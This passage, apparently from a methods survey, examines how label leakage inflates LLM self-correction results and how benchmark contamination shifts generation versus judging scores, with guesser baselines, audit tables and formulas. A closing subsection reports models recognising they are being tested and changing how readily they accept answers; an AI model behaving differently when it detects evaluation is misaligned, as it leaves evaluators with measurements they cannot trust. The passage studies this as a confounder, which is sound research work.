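| Deciding when to stop | The loop ends as soon as the model writes 4,042 |
| Tuning the prompts | The researcher tries many review prompts on the test problems and keeps the one with the best final score |
| Choosing examples for the prompt | The examples include solved test problems |

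Tuned prompts and examples are the hardest of these to spot, because researchers used the reference answers before the self-correction loop started, and the loop's code may never read them. The effect of the stopping rule is the easiest to calculate.

### A guesser that seems to correct itself

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of five-option questions correctly. An outside label then tells it which answers are wrong, and it replaces each of those with a random option that it has not tried. Four options remain for each wrong answer, so it finds the correct one a quarter of the time, and accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. In the second round, three options remain for the 30% that are still wrong, and accuracy rises to 80%. Two more rounds take it to 100%. With a first accuracy of $G$ and $m$ options, accuracy after $r$ rounds is

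$$A_r=G+(1-G)\,\frac{r}{m-1}.$$

The model has not judged anything. The test used the label to pick out the model's wrong answers, so its correct answers were never changed, which makes a large difference to accuracy. If the same guesser changes a random 20% of its answers without the label, it loses 12 points by changing correct answers and gains 2 by fixing wrong ones, so its accuracy falls to 50%.

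To see what a model needs in order to improve without a label, let $d_w$ be the share of its wrong answers that it changes, $d_c$ the share of its correct answers that it changes, and $q$ the share of changed wrong answers that become correct. If each question has one correct answer, one round changes accuracy by

$$(1-G)\,d_w\,q-G\,d_c .$$

If a label stops the model from changing correct answers, $d_c$ is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Without the label, accuracy rises only if $d_w/d_c$ is greater than $G/\big((1-G)q\big)$. To improve, a model that starts at 80% accuracy and fixes a third of the wrong answers it changes must be more than 12 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one. A model could therefore be fairly good at spotting its errors and still lose accuracy by revising, so failed self-correction is weak evidence of poor judging.

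Guessing hardly helps when the answer can be any number, but using the label to choose which answers to retry still raises accuracy, because the model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose a model always solves 50% of the problems, never solves 30%, and solves each of the other 20% half the time. Its first attempt scores 60% on average. If the researcher has it retry only the problems it got wrong, it solves half of the 10% it missed by chance and reaches 65% without any critique. The right baseline for an open question is therefore a plain retry that uses the same label.

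### The same loop with and without labels

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what happens when the label is removed. They started from two 2023 prompting methods, RCI and Reflexion, whose reported gains had relied on labels. RCI had raised accuracy by about 7 points on GSM8K and 15 on CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life. In the tests, the model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review available, for up to two rounds. In one version, the loop stopped when the answer matched the label. In the other, the model decided whether to keep its answer without the label.

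| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, label stops the loop | Two rounds, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain in the table turns into a loss when the label goes. (HotpotQA asks questions that require several facts, and the models had to answer from memory.)

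In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues also calculated what a guesser would score on CommonSenseQA with the same label. After two rounds, a guesser that started from GPT-3.5's answers would reach 87.9%, close to the model's 89.7%. One that started from GPT-4's answers would reach 91.0%, well above the model's 85.5%. GPT-4 fixed 7 of its 36 errors on the 200 questions it answered, while a guesser would fix 18 on average. A guesser never returns to an option that has failed, whereas GPT-4 tended to stick to its first answers, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it had less knowledge than a guesser.

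The evidence that self-correction makes answers worse is less consistent. After self-correcting, GPT-4 answered 13 fewer questions out of 200 correctly on GSM8K, but only 4 fewer on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, answered two or three fewer correctly on each benchmark, which could be chance. Llama-2 70B fell much further, from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K.

Prompt wording explains some of the large drops. One prompt included the instruction "find problems with your answer", which suggests that there are some. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 43.5% after one round when the prompt stated that the answer could be right or wrong and asked for any serious problems. It fell only to 58.0% when the prompt asked the model to verify the answer. Huang and colleagues chose a newer version of GPT-3.5 because an older one almost always judged its first answer correct. The older version would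 presumably have shown little change in either direction.

They did not search for the best review prompt, and the first version of the paper gives a good reason. Such a search uses feedback from people or labelled examples, so the model is no longer correcting itself unaided. A researcher could also spend the same effort on the first prompt and might get the same improvement without a second call.

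A loop also produces more text than a single answer, so it needs a baseline with the same budget. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for *multi-agent debate*, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise one another's answers. They set it against a majority vote over independent answers to GSM8K:

| Total answers generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% | – |
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
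| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate scores more than 6 points higher than a single answer, but with nine answers it scores 5 points lower than a simple vote. Its gain over a single answer could therefore come entirely from having several answers to compare rather than from the criticism. The paper does not compare the single-model loop with a vote over the same number of answers, so this table doesn't give an exact figure for that loop.

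### First answers that leave room for improvement

A self-correction loop can seem to work even without labels if the first prompt is poor. *Self-Refine*, a well-known 2023 method, was tested on a task in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them, but the review prompt then asked which were missing, so the model could improve by following this added instruction without having to find an error. The original study reported that the share of concepts used rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and got a rise from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they told the model at the start to include all the concepts, the first attempt reached 81.8%, and the Self-Refine review lowered it to 75.1%.

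Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed studies published up to May 2024 and sorted the study designs by the information available to the correction step and the quality of the first answer. They call a first answer "best-possible" if the model produced it with every resource the correction step will have.

| Design | What distinguishes it | What it can test |
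|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | The same model and information produce the first answer and the correction | Whether a model can improve its best answer unaided |
| Fair but asymmetric | The correction uses extra information, and the first answer already used whatever it could | Whether outside information helps to improve the best first answer |
| Unfair | The first answer lacked instructions, tools or training that it could have had | Only whether the final output beats other methods |
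| Unrealistic | The loop uses information that no user would have, such as the reference answer | None of these |

They place RCI in the unrealistic group because of its stopping rule, and one of the Reflexion experiments because its feedback came from checking for an exact match with the reference answer. Their examples of weak first answers include early work on harmful output, in which the first prompt never asked the model to avoid harm. For some Self-Refine tasks, the first prompt contained worked examples with wrong labels, while the correction prompt had correct ones. Using a search engine only for the correction is unfair in the same way, since the model could have searched before it first answered.

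After setting such designs aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which a prompted model successfully corrected itself on general tasks. They make an exception for tasks whose answers split into parts that are easy to check. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

Their standards apply to negative results too. A researcher who reports that self-correction fails should have used a strong review prompt, and should say so if the test withheld a tool that real users would have. By these standards, the largest drops in the CommonSenseQA table are poor evidence about what a careful review could achieve.

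Some tests that use labels may still be useful. Labels that mark answers as right or wrong replace the model's judgment with a perfect one, so the test isolates the model's ability to produce a better answer. The result is informative as long as the researcher compares it with guessing or a plain retry and does not present it as a measure of judging.

### Feedback that a user would really have

Some outside feedback, however, is available in ordinary use. A programmer can run a program to see whether it passes its tests, and nobody needs to withhold the result from the model. Huang and colleagues accept this, and Kamoi and colleagues class experiments that use such feedback as fair, on the grounds that the first attempt cannot easily use a code interpreter.

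When a model corrects its code using test results, its score measures the model and the tests together. Suppose a model's first program is correct on 60% of tasks, and the tests catch every faulty one. If the model discards each faulty program and writes a new one, it solves a quarter of those tasks, and accuracy rises to 70%. If it reads the error message and repairs the program, it solves 40% of them, and accuracy rises to 76%. Of the 16 points gained, 10 come from knowing which programs failed and 6 from using the error messages. None comes from the model's judgment of its code, but a report that gives only the rise from 60% to 76% would not show that.

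The tests that guide the repair should also differ from those that decide the final score. Otherwise, an incorrect program that happens to pass the tests ends the repair loop and is then counted as correct.

Some studies openly give the model far more help than a user could. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini had access to nearly complete reference answers when it wrote feedback on each failed attempt, yet the solving models still left some errors uncorrected. Those failures are informative because the feedback was so favourable, but a success would reveal little about whether a model can find its own errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the reference answers to select the problems that a model got wrong, then has the model find the faulty step and continue from the point before it. Models corrected more errors when they had written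 their reasoning as separate, structured thoughts than as ordinary text. Both formats had the same help with choosing the problems, so the difference between them is more meaningful than the gain from either one.

### Does the negative result hold for newer models?

Without labels, the results for reasoning models depend strongly on the task, even though training has taught many of them to check their work as they go.

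Models still improve little on problems that are hard to check. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked each response against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. When the models had to decide for themselves what to improve, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. The commercial reasoning models ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.3% and GPT-5 29.1%, so a lack of room to improve cannot explain the small gains.

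When Lee and colleagues told the models which criteria they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. But they had built most of the checklists from reference answers, so this feedback revealed part of the answer. The same checklists also determined the score. The experiment shows that the model can act on specific criticism, and that its main obstacle without such criticism is finding out what is missing.

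Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, separated finding an error from fixing it. They used 709 mathematics questions with four options. In one condition the model simply reviewed its earlier answer. In another, the prompt also told it whether that answer was correct. The last column below adds what a guesser would score if it kept every correct answer and replaced each wrong one with one of the three other options:

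| Model | First answer | Unaided review | Told right or wrong | Guesser told right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 80.7% | 87.2% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 79.1% | 86.5% | 86.7% |

Each of these models gained from the label, but none did better than the guesser. Mistral and Llama fixed only about 17% of their wrong answers, half the rate expected from guessing. DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the main test, fixed 41.3%. But its starting accuracy was 94.8%, which left few wrong answers to fix, so its advantage over guessing was only about three questions. Without the label, its accuracy rose only to 95.3%. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

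These models had some ability to judge their answers. In unaided review, they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as correct ones. By the formula above, that may not be enough to raise accuracy. If 41.3% of the wrong answers that DeepSeek-R1 changes become correct, it has to change wrong answers about 44 times as often as correct ones before accuracy rises. A researcher who looked only at the final score would conclude that the model could not detect its errors at all.

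Tao and colleagues offer the more general explanation that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the answer without new information from outside. This seems too strong for problems where the question already determines the answer. For example, a model that drops a carry when multiplying 47 by 86 only needs to redo the calculation.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found large gains without labels on a task of this kind. In SAT problems, the model has to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the formula. They also tested BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table shows accuracy before and after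 the review:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0% | 17.0 → 25.7% | 27.8 → 26.5% | 9.5 → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6% | 28.8 → 31.9% | 35.0 → 34.5% | 11.0 → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7% | 35.3 → 47.0% | 39.0 → 42.8% | 13.5 → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9% | 38.2 → 43.4% | 42.0 → 47.8% | 16.5 → 23.5% |
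| Gemini Pro (version 2.5 or 3) | 97.0 → 100% | 80.9 → 82.3% | 84.0 → 85.1% | 34.2 → 35.4% |

The SAT gains look like real error detection, because the models almost never changed a correct solution to a wrong one. Even Mistral did so on only 2.1% of the problems, and it corrected a wrong solution on 32.5%. Within BBEH, the gain tended to be larger on tasks that two language models had rated as easier to verify.

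The HLE gains are less convincing. DeepSeek V3.1 kept only 37% of its correct answers and fixed 17% of its wrong ones. If the questions have five options on average, random guessing would score 20%, more than any of the four weaker models scored at first. A model that starts below chance can improve by switching to other options at random. Stav and colleagues also did not compare the review with a majority vote or with a second attempt that ignores the first. Some of the gains, even on SAT, may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from judging the earlier answer.

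Studies of competition mathematics report small improvements. In *Think Twice* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 80.3% to 83.1% on the 2024 AIME over four rounds of thinking, which is less than one extra problem out of 30 on average. In *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026), a model works in rounds and carries forward short notes about what worked and what to avoid. In each of three runs on the 2025 AIME, two models using this method beat majority votes over 64 of their own answers, a stronger baseline than most studies use. But the votes scored 96.7% and 93.3%, or 29 and 28 problems out of 30, so the margin could be a single problem. A harder test with the same total amount of generated text for both methods would show whether the advantage is real.

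The claim that language models cannot correct their own reasoning is therefore no longer safe to generalize. It still fits the unaided results on RefineBench and the four-option mathematics questions fairly well, but it fails on SAT. Models released later in 2026 may differ. The objection to tests that use labels doesn't depend on the model, since the guesser's gain is the same for any model with the same starting accuracy.

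### An information audit

Before running a self-correction test, a researcher can write down what each step is allowed to read. For a test of unaided correction, the list might look like this:

| Step | May read | May not read |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts and examples | Separate development problems | Test problems and test scores |
| First answer | The question and the full task instructions | The reference answer |
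| Review and revision | The same, plus the model's own earlier text | The grade, or any text written from the reference answer |
| Stopping | The model's own verdict, or a fixed number of rounds | Whether the answer is correct |
| Final grading | Everything | – (but it sends nothing back to the loop) |

If the model can use a search engine or a code interpreter during review, it should also have that tool when writing its first answer, wherever the tool would be usable. The simplest way to check the finished code for leaks is to store the reference answers where only the final grader can reach them. If the self-correction loop then stops working, it was reading those answers.

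If the code is too tangled for that, the researcher can rerun the test with shuffled labels. The final grader keeps the true reference answers, but every other part of the system gets the label or answer from a different, randomly chosen problem. The researcher has to shuffle the labels before the system chooses which answers to revise. If nothing in the loop depends on the labels, accuracy should stay the same apart from sampling noise.

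The guesser from the start of this section shows what a leak would look like. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 70% after one round with true labels. With shuffled labels, it keeps a random 60% of its answers, of which 60% are correct, and replaces the other 40%, of which only 10% end up correct. Its accuracy falls to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. The labels account for the entire 30-point difference between the two runs.

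When labels only mark answers as right or wrong, shuffling them leaves many true by chance (52% in this example). Reversing every label is a more sensitive test, and would lower the guesser's score to 0%. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses a control of this kind in training, where a model learns from records of its own successful corrections. It replaces the feedback in those records with different feedback, which reverses the verdict on tasks where the feedback is only a right-or-wrong verdict.

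Neither rerun detects a leak from prompts that the researcher tuned on the test problems or that include examples from them, because the prompts stay the same when the labels change. To find such a leak, the researcher has to freeze the prompts and repeat the test on new problems. If the test problems were in the model's training data, even a loop that passes the audit may rely on memorized answers.

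## What changes when the model has seen the test

A model whose training data included "47 × 86 = 4,042" can give that answer, or judge it correct, without multiplying. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can therefore raise both the generation score and the judging score. The gap between the scores stays the same only if both rise by the same amount, which is doubtful.

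### Why memory may help one task more than the other

To write 4,042 from memory, a model has to retrieve all four digits with only the question as a cue, but to accept it, the model only has to judge that it fits the question better than another number would. A model that has weakly memorized the training text may therefore be able to accept the answer but not write it.

The effect probably also depends on what the training data contained. The table gives expectations based on what each task requires, not measurements.

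| Seen in training | Help with generating | Help with judging |
|---|---|---|
| The question and its final answer | Large if the model can recall the answer | Large for short answers, which the model can compare with the one it remembers |
| The question and its options, without the key | Small | Small or harmful, because the wrong options are as familiar as the right one |
| A worked solution | Large, because the model can repeat it or reuse the method | Large for the final answer, but smaller for a flaw in the reasoning |

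The last row matters most for proofs. If a model remembers the official proof, it can easily accept a candidate that follows the same route. But a wrong proof may also follow that route, except for one bad line. Remembering the official proof doesn't reveal the error, because the bad line isn't in it, and the familiar parts may even encourage the model to accept the wrong proof.

### Teaching models invented facts

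The closest controlled evidence comes from training experiments by Davidson and colleagues. They invented 150 facts in categories such as medicine and politics, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. These facts could not have appeared in any model's earlier training, so the researchers controlled all exposure to them. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight models on them, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The training data contained only these sentences, with no questions or requests for a verdict.

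After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to supply the missing half of each fact and to judge proposed answers. In all eight models, verification improved before generation. At one stage, the models judged answers well above chance but could produce almost none of them. With more training the two scores usually converged, sooner in the larger models, although the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training text, fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

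Whether a model learns to generate or to judge the answers first is better evidence than the size of the gap between its scores. An untrained model generates none of the invented answers but can get 50% balanced accuracy at judging them by guessing, so the raw gap is about 50 points before training.

The wrong candidates also seem to have been easy. The false pairings that Davidson and colleagues describe pair an invented answer with something real, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. The models' accuracy on these pairings hardly changed during training, so the improvement in verification must have come mostly from accepting true pairings. A harder test would pair Blue Striped Axzazari with another invented drug from the same training set. If a model accepted that pairing too, it would have learned that both names were familiar, but not which names belonged together.

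In a second experiment, the researchers took models that had learned the invented facts and trained them further on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' accuracy at generating the invented answers collapsed, while their accuracy at verifying them declined more slowly and then levelled off. Part of this difference is again due to chance, since a model that forgets everything can still score 50% on verification by guessing. But verification accuracy levelled off higher for larger models and for those trained longer on the invented facts, which guessing would not explain.

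In the third experiment, the researchers rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer. The models generated only the new answer but accepted both the old and new ones, which is the confusion described earlier. The new sentences never stated that the old answer was false. Similarly, if a benchmark's publishers correct a reference answer, a model that has seen both versions might generate the corrected answer and still accept the faulty one.

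### Exposure in frontier models

Davidson and colleagues summarise these results as three regimes. A model with too little exposure to a fact can neither generate nor verify it. With somewhat more exposure, the model can verify the fact but not generate it, and with enough exposure it can do both.

They looked for the same regimes in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, whose training data they could not inspect. Because they could not measure exposure directly, they compared topics that people write about more or less often, using events from 2002 to 2024, a period when the web grew greatly. For each year, they used 100 closing values of the S&P 500, 50 basketball scores and 40 lottery draws. Older events tended to fall in the first two regimes and recent ones in the third, with the S&P 500 values making the change earliest. Lottery numbers did not fully reach the third regime in any year. GPT 5.4's results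 on the 2013 basketball scores, described earlier, are an example of the middle regime, although whether a gap remains after correcting for chance depends on the correction.

This fits the training experiments, but it is weaker evidence because nobody knows how often each fact appeared in the training data. Refusals also affect the comparison, because the models refused only when they had to generate an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to state old lottery numbers, while the smaller Gemini models gave wrong ones. A model that often refuses can therefore show a larger gap between generating and judging than its memory alone would produce.

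Davidson and colleagues use the third regime to explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap on Natural Questions. This explanation seems doubtful because Song and colleagues' models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, though it could hold if each model knew some of the facts thoroughly and the rest not at all. But the models were also judging their own answers, which may be enough to explain the difference.

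Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, provide independent evidence that recall needs more than recognition does. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Models did worse on questions that reversed the order in which the source text gave the fact. For instance, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The disadvantage disappeared when the reversed questions were multiple-choice. If this carries over to benchmarks, a training text that states an answer in a different form from the test question could help a model recognise the answer without helping it produce one.

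Calderon and colleagues' main result is harder to interpret as a gap between what models store and what they recall. They found that GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. They count a fact as stored if a model passes either of two completion tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions about the fact. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each of these tests, it would appear to have stored 96% of the facts and to recall only 41%, even though every test was equally hard.

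Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues saw no such benefit when they raised the reasoning effort from low to medium. The two results are compatible, because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, and a little reasoning may give most of the benefit. Names may also be easier to recover by reasoning than index values or lottery numbers. In either case, a contaminated model that is allowed to reason only before its verdicts will show a gap between generating and judging that is partly due to the test.

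A third study shows how a grading error can make recognition seem to outlast recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on medical multiple-choice questions and tested it on TriviaQA. Its generation score on one set of facts fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while its multiple-choice score on the same facts barely changed. Of 300 answers the researchers examined that had been correct before the training but not after it, 77.3% were marked wrong because of their format or length. If that share held for the whole 19-point drop, less than 5 points would be a real loss of recall. The medical training had also given the model practice with multiple choice. Davidson and colleagues avoided the grading problem by counting an answer as correct if the invented name appeared anywhere in it.

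### What this suggests for benchmarks

These experiments suggest, but don't demonstrate, that light contamination of a benchmark raises the judging score more than the generation score, and that heavy contamination raises both and shrinks the gap between them.

To see when this would happen, let $G$ be a model's generation accuracy and $J$ its balanced accuracy without contamination. Suppose memory gives it the right answer on a share $e_G$ of the problems and the right verdicts on a share $e_J$, and that these shares are unrelated to how hard the problems are. Generation then rises by $e_G(1-G)$ and judging by $e_J(1-J)$, so the gap widens only if

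$$\frac{e_J}{e_G}>\frac{1-G}{1-J}.$$

The table applies this to a model that starts with 40% generation accuracy and 70% balanced accuracy. The last column uses the judging score, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.

| Exposure | $e_G$ | $e_J$ | Generation | Balanced accuracy | Raw gap | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% | +30 | 0 |
| Light | 10% | 50% | 46% | 85% | +39 | +24 |
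| Heavy | 90% | 95% | 94% | 98.5% | +4.5 | +3 |

In this example, generation has twice as much room to improve as judging, so the raw gap widens only if memory helps the model judge more than twice as many problems as it helps it answer. If memory helped with half the problems in both tasks, the raw gap would shrink from 30 points to 15. Light exposure could therefore narrow the raw gap if the model recalled answers nearly as often as it recognised them. The size of the gap also can't be used to estimate contamination, because a model that has memorised nearly everything may have a small gap.

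Extending the findings from invented facts to benchmarks is a large step, because Davidson and colleagues studied single facts that a model can learn only from text, whereas a model can solve many mathematics problems it has never seen. A model can learn who won a certain game only by being exposed to the answer, so a score without exposure makes little sense for that question. But a model that recalls the answer to 47 × 86 skips the calculation that the test was supposed to measure.

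### Little direct evidence about judging

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the same models at both generating and judging answers on both contaminated and fresh items. The closest experiment is in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 5,000 proofs that language models wrote and mathematicians graded. The problems came from public competitions, so the models may have seen them and their official solutions in training. The proofs they judged were new, so they could not have memorised verdicts on them.

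To estimate how much a remembered solution could help a judge, Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight judges the official solution along with each of 292 proofs. They regard this as a worst case, since a model can hardly remember a solution better than it can read one. Changes in accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +4.7 points and averaged about +1 point, and none was statistically significant. The accuracy of GPT-5, the best judge, fell from 89.3% to 89.0%.

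This is good evidence that contamination does not greatly inflate accuracy at judging proofs. It is weaker evidence about the two error rates, because only 36% of the proofs were correct. If the official solution had made a judge accept 9 percentage points more of the correct proofs and 5 points more of the wrong ones, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

The result does not extend to short answers. Chandak and colleagues found that a model marks answers to MATH problems much more accurately when it has the reference answers. A model that remembers a short reference answer could gain almost as much, because it can mark an answer just by comparing two numbers. Contamination may therefore inflate judging scores substantially on final-answer mathematics but hardly at all on proofs.

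*Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) reports that models with higher estimated contamination tended to be right more often about whether a conclusion followed from the rules of tax law. Gemini 3 Pro, with an estimated contamination of about 90%, was right 94.85% of the time, compared with 85.66% for GPT-4.1, with about 30%. But the more contaminated models were generally newer and may simply be better at law. The association was weak when models translated each case into a logic program instead of answering directly.

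Researchers could settle the question by contaminating a model on purpose. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) trained models on benchmark items, which raised accuracy by a few points to more than 50, depending on the model and the benchmark. To measure the effect on the gap between generating and judging, a researcher could train a model on a random half of a new set of problems, then score it at both tasks on both halves. The random split would make the halves equally hard, and varying the number of training passes would show whether the gap first widens and then shrinks.

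### Detecting memorised problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for contamination by giving models only the beginning of each problem. A model that has not seen the problem has little chance of completing it word for word. The table shows how often two models did so from the first 60% of the text:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
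|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Qwen model gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the unfinished MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which was newer than the Qwen model, Qwen got 2.0% right and Llama got 1.0%.

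Some endings are easy to guess, so these figures are convincing only when compared with Llama's results and with results on newer problems. Given the first 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the 2025 AIME problems and Llama completed 10.0%. A test's age alone is a poor guide to whether a model has seen it, because MinervaMath dates from 2022 and the Qwen model could complete almost none of it.

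In an earlier comparison, Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models had similar scores on MATH for generating answers and for verifying options one at a time. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text, so some of its generation score may come from recall. Nobody has measured how much recall contributes to its verification score.

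Contamination can also make a training method appear to work. Wu and colleagues confirmed that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on MATH-500. They then generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations, which no model could have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement on these problems. They conclude that the random rewards had brought out memorised answers. But the arithmetic problems are a different kind of task from those in MATH-500, so contamination may not be the whole explanation. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the answer format. A model that trains on its own verdicts could improve on an old benchmark for the same reason, even if the verdicts carried no information.

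A completion test can show that a model has memorised a problem, but failing the test does not prove that it hasn't. A model may know the answer without knowing the wording of the question, and *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) cautions against relying on such tests for models trained to reason. Newer models sometimes reproduce test material exactly. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the reference fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. When measuring how well a model judges answers, researchers should run completion tests on the candidate answers as well as the questions, because a benchmark's wrong options may be as familiar to the model as its correct ones.

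Another common test for contamination is to reword the question and see whether accuracy drops. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses this as one of its three methods. Rewording can detect dependence on exact wording, but it would hardly have affected the models that Davidson and colleagues trained, which had learned from ten different wordings and could answer questions in a form they had never seen.

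### Fresh problems and altered numbers

The most reliable control is to use problems written after the model's training data ended, including the data for any later fine-tuning. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers re-created a school mathematics benchmark with new problems. It also warns that an agent with web access can look up answers during the test, so even a new benchmark is unsafe once someone posts its solutions. Researchers should turn search off for both tasks or check what the model retrieved. Using newer problems does not work for tests of factual knowledge, because the training data cannot include the result of a game played after that data ended.

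If there are too few new problems, a researcher can change the numbers in old ones and recompute the answers. Changing 47 × 86 to 47 × 76 makes the correct answer 3,572. The wrong candidates have to be recomputed with the same errors, so 3,942, which came from a dropped carry, becomes 3,472. For longer problems, a program should compute the new answers, and someone has to check that the program represents the problem faithfully. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) creates altered versions only after models from different companies have independently derived matching answers to the original and the program has passed a separate audit.

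The altered problem can also be used to test directly for memory by offering the old answer, 4,042, which ends in the right digit, as a candidate. A model that rejects 3,472 but accepts 4,042 is probably recalling the original problem. The rejection rate for these candidates should be calculated separately, since they are harder for a contaminated model than for a clean one. A model that has seen the method keeps that advantage when the numbers are altered, and only new problems can remove it.

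With old and fresh problems in hand, the quantity to report is the difference between the two gaps:

$$D=(J_{\text{old}}-G_{\text{old}})-(J_{\text{fresh}}-G_{\text{fresh}}).$$

Light exposure would produce a positive $D$, and a negative $D$ suggests heavy exposure. The four scores should appear next to $D$, because it is zero if contamination raises both the generation and judging scores by 10 points.

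Differences in difficulty can also change $D$. If the fresh problems are harder, generation scores may fall more than judging scores even without contamination. Using altered versions of the same problems reduces this risk. Otherwise, a second model that shows no sign of having memorised the old problems can serve as a comparison. Wu and colleagues used Llama this way. Suppose $D$ is −8 points for the model under test and −3 for the comparison model. Contamination could then account for about 5 of the 8 points, if difficulty affects both models in the same way.

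A small set of fresh problems is rarely enough to estimate $D$ precisely. If the judging score minus the generation score has a standard deviation of 50 points across problems, the 95% margin of error for $D$ is about ±25 points with 30 old and 30 fresh problems, and about ±6 points with 500 of each. A single year of the AIME, which has 30 problems, therefore can't show whether contamination has changed a gap, although it may be enough for a completion test.

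### When the model recognises that it is being tested

A model can notice that it is taking a test even when the problems are new. Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to notice this in the lottery questions described earlier. Davidson and colleagues list this as a confounder for the most capable models and cite a report by Anthropic about similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6.

Recognising a test is likely to affect a model's verdicts more than its generated answers. Knowing that a question comes from a test doesn't help the model produce a basketball score, but it suggests that a proposed score may be false. The model can then change how readily it accepts proposed scores without knowing anything more about the game. When generating answers, it may mainly change how often it declines to answer.

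A researcher can check whether the test setting affects a model's verdicts by asking for the same verdicts in the usual test format and in an ordinary request, such as checking a figure in a draft article. If the acceptance rates for true and false candidates shift in the same direction, the setting has changed the model's threshold. A threshold-free score such as the AUC should then stay about the same. If the AUC changes too, the setting has affected how well the model tells true candidates from false ones, and the gap between generating and judging measured in the test may not apply to ordinary use.

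## Running one comparison with the controls in place

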